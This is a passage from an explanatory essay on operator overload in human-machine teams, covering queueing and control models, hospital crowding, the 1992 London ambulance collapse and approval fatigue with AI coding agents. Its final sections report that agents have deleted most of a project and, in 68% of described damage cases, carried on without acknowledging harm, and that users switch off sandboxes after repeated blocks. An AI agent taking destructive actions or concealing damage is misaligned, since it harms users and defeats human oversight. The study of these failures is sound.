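Hubbard and colleagues extended the model to organizations with several levels and found that overload at one level tends to spread to those above and below. An overloaded leader gives more bad orders, and the units below have to query them, undo them and carry out the corrections. An overloaded unit makes more mistakes and refers more questions to its leader. A unit that was coping with its own work can therefore fail because of mistakes made elsewhere.

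One simulated remedy was a broker, a component that moves tasks from overloaded units to less busy ones. It delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In a simple version of the example, two headquarters each receive six orders a round, and then one starts receiving seven. Without help, that headquarters passes a load of ten in the fourth round. If a broker divides all the work equally, each headquarters gets 6.5 orders a round. The collapse then comes later, in the eleventh round, but both headquarters fail.

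Sharing works if the team has enough spare capacity. If the busier headquarters received 6.7 orders instead of seven, it would still collapse without sharing, but with sharing each headquarters would receive 6.35 orders and both would survive. A broker can even out the load but can't add capacity. It may also hide a shortage, because no unit looks overloaded until they all are.

Hubbard and colleagues warn that artificial decision-makers could make such a collapse more likely if they act faster than their human leader. A human unit may need an hour to carry out a mistaken order, which gives the leader time to notice the mistake. Software may have acted on the order, passed it to other automated nodes and sent back several requests before the leader looks at it again. If that raised K from two to four in the example, the limit would fall to 5.75 orders a round, and a headquarters that had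 been coping with six would collapse.

Based on the model, it seems better to act before the threshold, for example by using software that predicts the leader's load and rearranges the team, or by letting units go ahead unless the leader objects. But all the results so far come from simulations and worked examples, and the numbers depend on assumed values of a, b and K.

### A similar model of interruptions

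The simulation in *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) has the same kind of threshold. Its unfinished work consists of interruptions, such as unclear radio messages, that people know how to handle but must stop and think about. Unresolved interruptions cause stress as they pile up. A little stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more error-prone, so more interruptions pile up.

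The simulated team normally deals with ten interruptions a minute. When the rate rose to 20 for one minute, the team worked faster and recovered. When it rose to 22 for one minute, the team collapsed, even though the rate had already returned to normal.

Uneven demand could also cause a collapse, even if average demand did not rise. In one pair of runs, the team coped with moderate random variation but collapsed after about an hour when the variation was twice as large. Chance had a big influence on how long teams lasted. Even at the lowest variability tested, some lasted 78 minutes and others 15,000. A team's long record of coping is therefore weak evidence that it has much spare capacity.

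The two models agree, but this doesn't confirm either of them, because both assume that overload harms performance and that poor performance adds to the load. Rudolph and Repenning also rely on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which says that performance first improves with stress and then declines. The law comes from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and critics dispute how well it applies elsewhere. However, the threshold depends only on the decline, which is easier to defend for urgent work. People can also cope by filtering or grouping their tasks, which in the model moves the threshold further away but doesn't remove it.

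The accidents Rudolph and Repenning discuss illustrate the idea but don't test it. They developed the model by analyzing the 1977 collision of two airliners on Tenerife, so that accident isn't independent evidence for it. They also apply the model to the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes to identify the aircraft. During that time the ship was fighting gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and some of the crew were hearing different messages in each ear. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the crew was already close to its threshold, but they have no measurement of its backlog.

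Their advice conflicts with the aim of making considered decisions, because a leader who stops to weigh alternatives resolves nothing in the meantime, and that delay can be enough to start the collapse. When the overload consists of familiar problems, they recommend following rules that someone has thought through in advance, such as the fixed time at which climbers on Everest must turn back even if they have not reached the summit.

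That advice suits problems for which a good rule exists. A short pause may be worth the time when a problem is both urgent and unfamiliar. In preliminary observations of simulated medical emergencies, Rudolph found that asking trainee doctors to list four or five symptoms and possible causes aloud often led them to a better solution in under two minutes.

### Why laboratory evidence is scarce

Laboratory studies of stress seldom test the loop, because the experimenter sets the workload. Participants who make a mistake score lower, but the mistake doesn't come back as another task. Researchers could test the model directly by giving all teams the same steady work and the same brief surge, but returning mistakes as new tasks to only half the teams. If the model is right, some of those teams should stay overloaded after the surge ends, while the teams whose mistakes aren't returned should recover.

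Existing experiments support parts of the mechanism. In the ship-surveillance task that Boag and colleagues reviewed, people worked harder under a tighter deadline but still became less accurate, as the S-curve predicts. In field trials with large drone swarms, however, the commander's spells of estimated overload passed within minutes, so overload doesn't always start a runaway.

### Full hospitals

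Hospitals offer some of the best field evidence that performance can stay steady and then drop sharply. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 83 German hospitals. It compared deaths in the first week with how full each patient's department was.

Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths until about 92.5% of the beds were full. Beyond that point, the risk of death rose quickly. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding, and the researchers attribute 78 deaths to it, or one in seven of the deaths in that group.

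Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by how a hospital absorbs extra work. Managers bring in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. Once these options run out, staff cut corners and stress causes further mistakes.

The study is observational, so crowding may not have caused all of these deaths. For example, hospitals short of beds may discharge their healthier patients early, which leaves a sicker group behind, though the researchers adjusted for this in their statistical model. An earlier study of heart and chest surgery patients found no significant effect of occupancy on deaths, while another, of 39 hospitals in Michigan, found a higher risk for patients admitted on the busiest days. A threshold could explain some of the disagreement, because averaging over all occupancy levels would dilute an effect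 that exists only at the highest ones.

These results support the S-curve more than the loop, because they don't show that a crowded department's mistakes created enough extra work to keep it crowded.

The study also gives a more favourable picture of a broker. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling beds among nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths due to crowding, though the hospitals did not pool them. The estimate depends on neighbouring hospitals filling up at different times, and an epidemic that filled all of them at once would leave few spare beds to share.

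### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

The closest real case to the loop is a collapse in ambulance dispatch. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the service switched fully to software that tracked the ambulances and chose which one to send, at 7 am on 26 October 1992. Dispatchers had previously overridden the software's suggestions when necessary and kept paper records as a backup. After the switch, they had no paper backup and used only the computer's choices.

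The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio blind spots, faulty equipment and crews who pressed the wrong status button all left errors in its records. Staff could correct these while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, they fell behind, and several kinds of extra work began to feed one another:

- The software sent two ambulances to one incident or chose one that was too far away, which left fewer for the next call.
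- It put incidents that crews had already dealt with back on the waiting list.
- It produced error messages for staff to resolve, and unresolved messages generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the computer, and urgent items scrolled off the screen.
- Patients whose ambulance was late rang again, which delayed the answering of new calls. The average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes.

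The inquiry found no evidence of the unusually high demand that managers blamed. On both days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than the October average. Phone calls, adjusted for repeats, were only 6% above average, so in the model's terms, new orders barely changed. The new way of working made errors more common and harder to correct, which lowered the load the team could bear until ordinary demand exceeded it.

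At one point somebody cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the computer. The inquiry thought this probably left more incidents without an ambulance. In the model, discarding the backlog is the only way to stop a late-stage runaway, but in a real control room the discarded messages can be about people who still need help.

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to its earlier, partly manual method, with more people answering calls. This worked reasonably well for a week, until an unrelated programming error crashed the computer. The recovery is good evidence that the new method had caused the collapse. But the service changed the software's role and the number of staff together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the recovery. The first errors also came from poor data and untested software rather than from hurried decisions by a human leader. Hubbard and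 colleagues' model matches only the next stage, when uncorrected errors created more work and left less time to correct later ones.

### Overload that crosses between organizations

During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's remote agents fell behind on requests from cars at dark traffic lights. This is weaker evidence for the loop, because the power cut itself caused most of the surge in requests. Nobody outside the company knows how many more requests the slow answers caused.

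The blackout does show overload spreading to another organization. SFMTA reports that the city's emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis, but already busy dispatchers also had to call Waymo about stopped cars and wait on hold. At the substation where the outage began, firefighters had to move a robotaxi to let other fire engines through.

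The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. This fits a backlog that persists after new demand stops, but people may also have been reporting cars that had been stuck for some time. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

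KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. If Waymo kept staff in reserve for this line, a surge of questions from its cars would not delay a call about a blocked ambulance.

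## How can a model of the human leader be built into the controller?

Engineers usually give a controller a model of the machines it directs, such as how quickly an aircraft turns, so that it can predict the effect of a command. They can also give it a model of the human leader, so that it can send the leader fewer tasks, or pass some to other people, before the leader becomes overloaded.

The simplest model treats the leader as a delay in a feedback loop. More complex models predict how accurate the leader will be with a given queue of tasks, or whether someone else should make the decision.

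### The person as a delay

Pilots are hard to model because they adapt. McRuer, Graham and colleagues wrote in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965), a report for the US Air Force, that the pilot's "enormously adaptive nature" made a mathematical description exceedingly difficult. McRuer's crossover model avoids this difficulty by describing the pilot and the aircraft together. A pilot flies a sluggish aircraft differently from a responsive one, and this adjustment makes the combination behave much the same in both cases.

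Suppose a pilot is trying to hold a heading while gusts push the aircraft off it. In the model, the aircraft turns back at a rate proportional to the error a moment earlier:

rate of correction at time t = ω꜀ × error at time t − τ

The effective delay, τ, includes the pilot's reaction, the lag in the muscles and any delay in the equipment. The crossover frequency, ω꜀, measures how strongly the pilot corrects. At two radians per second, an error of one degree makes the aircraft turn back at two degrees per second. Engineers usually write the same relationship in terms of frequency, as *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) does:

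Yₕ(jω) Yₚ(jω) = ω꜀ e^(−jωτ) / jω

Yₕ is the pilot's response to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, Yₚ is the aircraft's response to the pilot, and j is the square root of −1.

The delay limits how strongly the pilot can correct. A pilot who responds to an old error may still be turning left after the aircraft has swung past the right heading. At the crossover frequency, the heading lags a quarter of a cycle (π/2 radians) behind the error because a turn takes time to build up, and the delay adds another ω꜀τ. If the total lag reaches half a cycle (π radians), each correction pushes the aircraft further in the direction it has already strayed. The loop is therefore stable only if

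ω꜀τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the crossover frequency has to stay below about 5.2 radians per second. At 1.2 or less, the aircraft returns to its heading without overshooting. At 3, it overshoots a few times and settles, and above 5.2 the swings keep growing.

This limit also applies to someone driving a car remotely. If the network adds 0.3 seconds to the round trip, the total delay doubles and the limit falls to 2.6 radians per second. A driver who still corrects at three radians per second would make the car weave more and more widely. Gentler corrections would keep the car stable, but it would follow the road less closely.

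A decision that takes thought adds a much longer delay. Suppose a naval operator keeps a group of boats in position and bases each correction on where the boats were ten seconds earlier. The crossover frequency then has to stay below 0.16 rad/s, so the operator can correct at most about 16% of the error per second, or about 4% to avoid overshooting. A leader who needs time to think should therefore set the boats' destination and leave the steering to a machine.

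That last example applies the model beyond its evidence, which comes from people tracking an error continuously. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) explains that the crossover model describes a single control loop, and only near the crossover frequency. Engineers have extended it to unstable aircraft and a wider range of frequencies. For several loops at once, they use a different method, the optimal control model. None of these models represents a pilot who stops to compare two courses of action.

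The basic model also assumes that the pilot does not adapt. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, the simulated pilot adjusts until pilot and aircraft together behave as the crossover model predicts. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) adds a reaction delay to a simulated pilot who works with a controller that also adapts. The delay makes the mathematics much harder because the simulated pilot has to predict the future state of a system that keeps changing. Designers can use these models to test a controller in simulation before a pilot flies with it.

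### How long should each task get?

When the human leader makes separate decisions, the controller needs a model of the leader's accuracy instead of their steering. In Srivastava and colleagues' surveillance system, drone footage waits in a queue and the operator examines it in order of arrival. The software recommends how long to spend on each piece by giving credit for accuracy and subtracting a penalty for the time that footage spends waiting.

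The accuracy curve from the drift-diffusion model, with evidence of quality 0.5, gives a simple example. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and each task in the queue, including the one on screen, costs 0.01 points per second. If the operator spends t seconds on a task while n tasks are in the queue,

net value = Φ(0.5√t) − 0.01nt

The operator should stop looking when another second would add less accuracy than it costs.

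| Tasks in the queue | Best time for the next task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 s | 94% |
| 2 | 5.8 s | 89% |
| 3 | 4.0 s | 84% |
| 5 | 2.3 s | 77% |
| 10 | 0.8 s | 67% |

The task at the front of a long queue gets the least time, because everything behind it has to wait. If five tasks arrive together and no more follow, the operator should spend 2.3 seconds on the first and 9.4 on the last. An urgent threat could get only 2.3 seconds because it was first in the queue.

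Srivastava and colleagues let the designer give some tasks more weight. If the first of the five tasks were worth ten points instead of one, with the same penalty for waiting, the operator should spend 13.5 seconds on it and would be right 97% of the time. The weighting works only if the software can recognize an important task before the operator looks at it.

New tasks usually keep arriving, so the longer an operator spends on one task, the longer the queue grows. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by using receding-horizon control. In their simulations, before the operator starts each task, the software calculates the best time to spend on each of the next five. It uses the known details of tasks already in the queue and average values for those that haven't arrived. It recommends only the first of these times, then makes a new plan from the updated queue.

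The penalty also includes tasks that arrive while the operator is working. If a new task arrived every ten seconds in the worked example, the best time for a single task would fall from 9.4 seconds to about 6.7 seconds, even without counting the effect on later decisions.

In a simulated mission with one drone and four regions, the queue grew substantially while the operator was close to confirming an anomaly. More footage added little to the operator's already strong suspicion, and the software followed a special rule that gave such tasks their full deadline. After the software confirmed the anomaly, it dropped waiting tasks until only one was left. Some of the dropped footage could have shown a problem elsewhere.

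### Several quick answers or one careful one

The software combines the operator's answers about each region into a running score. The score rises when the operator reports an anomaly and falls when the operator reports nothing unusual, though never below zero. An answer counts for more if the operator had enough time to be accurate. The software declares an anomaly when the score passes a threshold, which was five in the simulation, and it sends the drone more often to regions with high scores.

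If the operator is equally accurate on both kinds of region, an "anomaly" answer adds the natural logarithm of the odds that the operator is right. A careful answer, which is 94% accurate, adds about 2.7, so two in a row are enough, and they take 19 seconds of the operator's time. A quick answer, which is 77% accurate, adds about 1.2, so five in a row are needed, but they take only 11 seconds.

Quick answers therefore look more efficient, but the calculation holds only if the operator's mistakes are independent. Someone who mistakes a shadow for a vehicle may do so every time the drone returns. The operator may also never make a considered decision about the region, because the conclusion comes from software that combines five quick answers.

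### Protecting time to think

An operator with five tasks can score well without understanding any of them. Guessing gets half the answers right, and 2.3 seconds is hardly enough time to understand a scene and weigh an alternative explanation.

A more realistic model can produce worse recommendations. Suppose the operator needs four seconds to take in the scene before any useful evidence builds up. With four tasks in the queue, the best plan is still to spend about seven seconds looking. With five, guessing immediately scores highest. Srivastava and colleagues' software can similarly allocate no time to a task when the penalty for waiting is high. A designer should ensure that such a task is recorded as undecided, so that nobody mistakes a guess for an approval.

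One remedy is to set a minimum time for each task. If tests showed that operators needed at least eight seconds for a considered decision, the controller could be programmed never to recommend less. In the example with five tasks and no new arrivals, the operator would finish in 41 seconds instead of 24, and average accuracy would rise from 85% to 92%. The extra waiting would lower the total score by about 7%. That seems a small loss when the decisions matter, although it would be larger if the penalty for waiting were higher.

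A minimum time doesn't guarantee that the operator uses it to think. It also limits the operator to seven or eight tasks a minute, so the queue will keep growing if more arrive. The controller must therefore limit how many tasks it admits. With no more than two in the queue, the best time in the table never falls below 5.8 seconds, and with only one it stays at 9.4 seconds.

Another operator might take the remaining tasks, or the machines might wait in a safe state. If each second of waiting does as much harm outside the queue as in it, the limit only hides the delay. For example, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is equally harmful whether or not its request has reached an operator's screen.

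### Allowing for a tired operator

Because people don't work equally well all day, Srivastava and colleagues also model fatigue, memory and recent workload. In one simulation, whenever the operator's utilisation passed 85%, the software recommended a rest long enough to bring it down to 70%. They assumed that people start tasks more slowly when they have been too busy or too idle.

In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, Gupta and Srivastava (2022) describe software that chooses whether the operator should examine the next task carefully, examine it normally, skip it or rest first. Careful work earns a higher reward but takes longer and tires the operator faster. The software bases its choice on the length of the queue and a single number for the operator's mental state, which rises with work and falls with rest.

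In Gupta and Srivastava's main example, the software recommends careful work when the queue is short and the operator is near the best state, and normal work as the queue grows. It recommends that an overworked operator rest if the queue is short and skip tasks if it is long. With some other settings, the advice changes erratically as the queue grows. It can go from careful work to skipping, then to normal work and back to skipping. Gupta and Srivastava worry that operators would stop trusting such advice. They prove that the advice changes in a consistent order if the options differ enough in how long they take.

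The software needs a real-time measure of the operator's state. Gupta and Srivastava suggest brain-wave sensors or eye tracking, but their calculations assume a perfect reading and an operator who follows every recommendation. A perfect reading is an optimistic assumption, since workload models still perform poorly on people whose data they weren't trained on. Gupta and Srivastava tested the design only numerically and leave experiments with people to future work.

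Firouznia, Peng and Hui (2018), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks*, propose a more detailed model of the operator's mind, based on neuroscience. It represents how stress can change the way a person decides, from weighing all the cues to relying on the best one or two. The share of attention that cue m receives is

aₘ = e^(γqₘ) / Σ e^(γqᵢ)

Here qₘ is the reliability of cue m, the sum covers all the cues, and γ is a gain that changes with arousal. For three cues with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a gain of 1 divides attention almost equally. A gain of 20 gives 87% of attention to the most reliable cue and less than 2% to the least reliable. The controller would move tasks between the person and the automation to keep the person's success rate near its best. But it would have to infer the gain from external measurements, and an error could make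 it treat a careful operator as a stressed one.

### Which tasks should reach the person?

A controller can also protect the leader's time by deciding the easy cases itself. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, designed a way to choose which cases to refer, and tested it on people. The machine first examines a whole batch of radar contacts and estimates the chance that each one is hostile. It then compares the expected cost of deciding a case itself with the cost of asking the person:

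referral index = machine's expected cost − person's expected cost

The person's cost depends on how many cases the machine refers, because a busier person makes more mistakes. For each possible number of referrals, the software picks the cases with the highest indices and adds up the savings. It then chooses the number that saves the most.

In the experiment, participants lost 8 points for calling a harmless contact hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one. People who followed their instructions correctly would identify 87% of hostile contacts and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model roughly matched people's results. It assumes that a person can handle ten cases in two minutes and answers the rest at random. The table applies this model to a person with no more than ten cases and to one with 15.

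| Chance that the contact is hostile | Machine's expected cost | Saving from referral, up to 10 cases | Saving from referral, 15 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | −0.15 | −1.37 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.71 | −0.52 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −0.64 | −2.09 |

The 40% case is worth referring even to an overloaded person because the machine's uncertainty is so high, while the 10% case is worth referring only if the person has time to examine it.

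Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy changed with load by having participants classify six, nine, 12 or 15 contacts in each two-minute round. A separate group then worked under two referral policies, one that used the index and one that sent seven randomly chosen cases from each batch of 30. The index policy had a significantly lower average cost across the 14 participants included in the analysis.

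This is good evidence that choosing cases by their uncertainty beats choosing at random, a weak baseline. It is less clear that the number of referrals has to vary between batches, because in simulations a policy that referred a fixed number of cases, chosen by index, did almost as well. A steady load may also be less stressful, so the simpler policy could be better in practice.

The first experiment also left out many of the slowest people, because the researchers discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This removed ten of the 28 participants, and the remaining 18 supplied the accuracy figures for the controller. A controller built from those figures would probably send too many cases to someone like the ten who were excluded.

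The participants all followed a fixed decision tree, which took them about 9 to 15 seconds per contact. Because they were applying a rule, the experiment shows how to share out careful classification but provides little evidence about decisions for which no rule exists. Hiding the machine's assessment from the person should help with those decisions, because the person can't copy it.

### Who should decide what?

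Sometimes someone other than the leader is the best person to make a decision. Hubbard and colleagues propose a controller that looks ahead and changes who is responsible for each decision. In their example, a foreman, a scout and a robot try to put out a fire at a large chemical plant. The foreman watches from an observation post, the scout finds where to drop the extinguishing material, and the robot drops it. The team faces four decisions.

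| Decision | Other decisions it depends on |
|---|---|
| When and where to call an escape vehicle for the foreman | The target and timing of the drop, and the flight path |
| When and where to drop the material | The foreman's escape |
| Which flight path to take to the target | The foreman's escape, and the target and timing of the drop |
| When and by what route the scout should leave | The foreman's escape, and the target and timing of the drop |

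The controller forecasts how hard and how urgent each decision will be over the next six hours, and how many options there will be. For example, the foreman has plenty of time and many ways to escape at first, but both shrink as the fire spreads. The controller then simulates different ways of dividing up the decisions, scores each one by the team's average accuracy, and uses the best one.

It also chooses how teammates share their decisions. A teammate can send each update immediately or wait until another asks. Immediate updates keep everyone informed but interrupt people who are busy. Anyone who decides without the information in the right-hand column gets an accuracy of zero.

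A team of three can divide four decisions among its members in 81 ways. If the other two members can each receive each decision at once, on request or not at all, the number of possible arrangements rises to 531,441. Hubbard and colleagues therefore search these arrangements with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best ones found so far.

How much it helps to move a decision depends on what the new decision-maker knows. Suppose the foreman has 12 seconds for three equally hard decisions. With four seconds each and evidence of quality 0.5, the foreman would be right 84% of the time. If the scout takes one of the decisions, after a message that occupies both for a second, and has equally good evidence, average accuracy rises to 90%. If the scout's evidence is half as good, the average is 85%. If the message also takes three seconds instead of one, the average falls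 to 83%, slightly worse than leaving all three decisions with the foreman.

In Hubbard and colleagues' simulation, the search produced a few sensible arrangements, which changed with the forecast. They call the results promising but didn't test the controller on a team. The simulation also used the same forecast no matter who made the decisions, although a different decision-maker might fight the fire differently and change what happens next.

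Hubbard and colleagues expect this kind of control to help most when events move fast and are hard to predict, because people then struggle to see that the team needs reorganizing. That is plausible, but a controller that relies on forecasts is also most likely to be wrong in those conditions. The score should also penalize each transfer of a decision between team members, so that decisions don't move back and forth with every new forecast.

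The designer also has to decide which responsibilities the controller may not reassign. A controller that scores arrangements on accuracy alone could give every decision to the robot if the robot's predicted accuracy were high enough. If the foreman must answer for where the material lands, that decision should stay with the foreman even when another arrangement scores better.

### Would leaders accept it?

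A controller like this takes some authority away from the leader. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues studied how people react when a robot assigns the work. Each of 24 participants led a robot and a human assistant in assembling a Lego model. The participant assigned all the tasks, chose only their own tasks, or left all the assignments to the robot.

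| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| The participant chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s |

Most participants preferred to leave the job to the robot, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing it. One found planning for three workers "a headache" and thought the robot did it much better. Another objected that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some suggested letting the robot assign the tasks and the person override it.

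When participants had a say in how work was divided, they gave themselves about 11% to 12% more than the robot would have given them. A leader who does this under pressure would become overloaded sooner, which is a reason to let the controller at least warn them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether an experienced commander would let software take away a decision or set a time limit for it. The participants were planning an unfamiliar job with pen and paper, and a poor plan wasted only a few minutes. The robot was also dividing up physical work, not judging how well the participant was thinking. A leader might find that kind of judgement harder to accept.

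Whether operators accept the recommended times affects performance as well as morale. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the operator spends exactly the recommended time on each task, but acknowledge that people who don't fully trust the software may decide for themselves how long to spend. The queue then grows faster than the controller predicts. Gupta and Srivastava suggest adding the probability that the operator complies to the model, but a designer would have to measure it with real operators.

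### Adapting to the person or allowing for error

All these controllers need numbers that describe the leader, and those numbers differ from person to person. Suppose the controller is set for evidence of quality 0.5, but one operator's is only 0.25. With one task in the queue, the operator still gets 9.4 seconds but is right 78% of the time instead of 94%. Allowing 9.4 seconds scores nearly as well as allowing the best time for this operator. The larger problem is that the controller gives the answers too much weight. Two mistaken reports would be enough for it to declare an anomaly, and the chance of two mistakes in a row is about 5% instead of 0.4%.

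An adaptive controller would try to learn the operator's true ability. Srivastava and colleagues suggest mixing in control tasks, for which the software already knows the answer. Measuring an accuracy of about 78% to within five percentage points takes about 260 control tasks. If one task in 20 is a control task and the operator completes a task every ten seconds, that requires almost 15 hours of continuous work, during which the operator's condition will change many times.

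Continuous control, such as steering, produces data much faster than occasional decisions do, which is a reason to expect adaptation to work sooner for it. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* describes a system based on the crossover model that continuously tracks how strongly a pilot responds and with how much delay. A sudden rise in the delay could indicate a problem within a single flight.

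A controller that learns accurately about its operator can also give slower people less time when the queue is long, even though they need more. If the controller learned that the operator's evidence was half as good, the best time for a single task would rise from 9.4 seconds to about 12. But with five tasks in the queue, it would fall from 2.3 seconds to 0.9, because each extra second would improve accuracy too little to justify the wait.

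A robust design uses settings that work for everyone within a plausible range, rather than learning each person's limits. If remote drivers' total delays run from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the designer keeps the crossover frequency below 2.6 radians per second, even though a driver with a delay of 0.3 seconds could safely go up to 5.2. The car then responds more slowly than necessary for most drivers, but it remains stable for the slowest. Some methods also tolerate moderate errors without special protection. Kaza and colleagues' simulations suggested that their referral policy could cope with errors of about 0.1 in the person's estimated rates of hits and false alarms.

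For considered decisions, the designer should first set a minimum decision time and a maximum queue length that suit slow operators. The controller can then adapt only within those limits, for example by reordering tasks, recommending a rest or giving someone extra time. An error in the model would then make the system somewhat less efficient, but it couldn't push the leader into deciding faster than people can think.

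## Do people who approve a machine's proposals consider them?

A controller can keep a request on the screen for eight seconds, but it can't make the operator read it. This matters most where machines produce proposals faster than people could draft them. Users of AI agents approve commands and changes to their files, and military staff approve targets that software has recommended. In both fields a person has the authority to refuse, but the record of an approval rarely shows whether that person considered the proposal or approved it out of routine.

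### How an approval prompt works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, by a program called a harness. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A coding session can include hundreds of these cycles. Before some actions, the harness stops and asks the user for permission.

Developers differ on which actions need the user's approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six major harnesses. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their editing tools changed a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor didn't. Users can often tell the harness not to ask again about a type of command. They can also turn off all prompts, which many call "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

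An approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effect. Approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code that file contains, even though the request looks routine. If an attacker has tampered with a component the project uses, an ordinary build command could copy the user's private keys without any sign of it in the prompt.

### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless. Software developers call it approval fatigue when it happens to someone answering permission requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's users are also trying to finish their own task while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and that each prompt delays the task.

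The drift-diffusion model suggests that even a careful person would catch few harmful requests this way. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and the evidence quality is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible starts out leaning heavily towards "harmless". The table compares that reviewer with one who treats both answers as equally likely.

| Time spent on the request | Harmful requests caught, if the reviewer expects 99% to be harmless | Harmful requests caught, if the reviewer starts neutral | Harmless requests refused by the neutral reviewer |
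|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5% | 76% | 24% |
| 5 seconds | 17% | 87% | 13% |
| 10 seconds | 55% | 94% | 6% |
| 20 seconds | 89% | 99% | 1% |

The first reviewer is right at least 99% of the time in every row, but misses five in six harmful requests when spending five seconds on each request. Starting neutral is the better policy if allowing a harmful action is about 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. But at five seconds per request, the neutral reviewer refuses about 15 harmless requests for each harmful one caught, and every refusal stalls the agent. Spending 20 seconds on each request largely solves both problems, but reviewing 300 requests would then take 100 minutes.

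Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also wears down the skills a reviewer needs, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code that passed its tests was correct. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach a model that its mistakes are acceptable. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from chatbots and older kinds of automation. It makes a good case that approval fatigue is likely but doesn't measure how common it is.

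### What developers have published

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its Claude Code agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which it published the previous month, reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience.

Users who approved 93% of proposals may have read them first. If 93% of the proposals were good, a careful reviewer would have approved about that many. The 7% refused shows that at least some users were paying attention some of the time. Learning more would require knowing how many of the approved actions were mistakes and how long people looked before approving, but Anthropic's figures include neither.

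Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the terms used for the naval boats, this is a move from command by permission towards command by negation. This is encouraging, but people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, and they may set it harder tasks. An interruption also shows that the user noticed one problem, but not how many they missed.

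Reducing the number of prompts may improve attention more than asking people to concentrate. In October 2025, Anthropic said that confining the agent to a sandbox, an area where it can work without access to the rest of the computer, had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If seven of every 100 prompts deserved refusal and the sandbox removed 84 harmless ones, seven of the remaining 16 would deserve refusal, and a user would have good reason to read each one.

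### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated, or weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers classified the causes, and a report could have several.

The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, and user review to 105. Of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action in 31, so six involved both.

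Automatic approval was thus a much more common factor than a misleading prompt, but Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Some protections have the same effect. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the harness offers to run the command again without it, and after enough offers users switch the sandbox off. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

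These counts can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions used it. It was a cause in 28% of the reports, but among Claude Code users alone, between 20% and 40% of sessions use it, so 28% isn't obviously high. People also report spectacular losses more readily than small ones. The study does establish how approval fails, including cases in which the user read the prompt and still couldn't have known what would happen.

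Users can't count on the agent to point out the damage either. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

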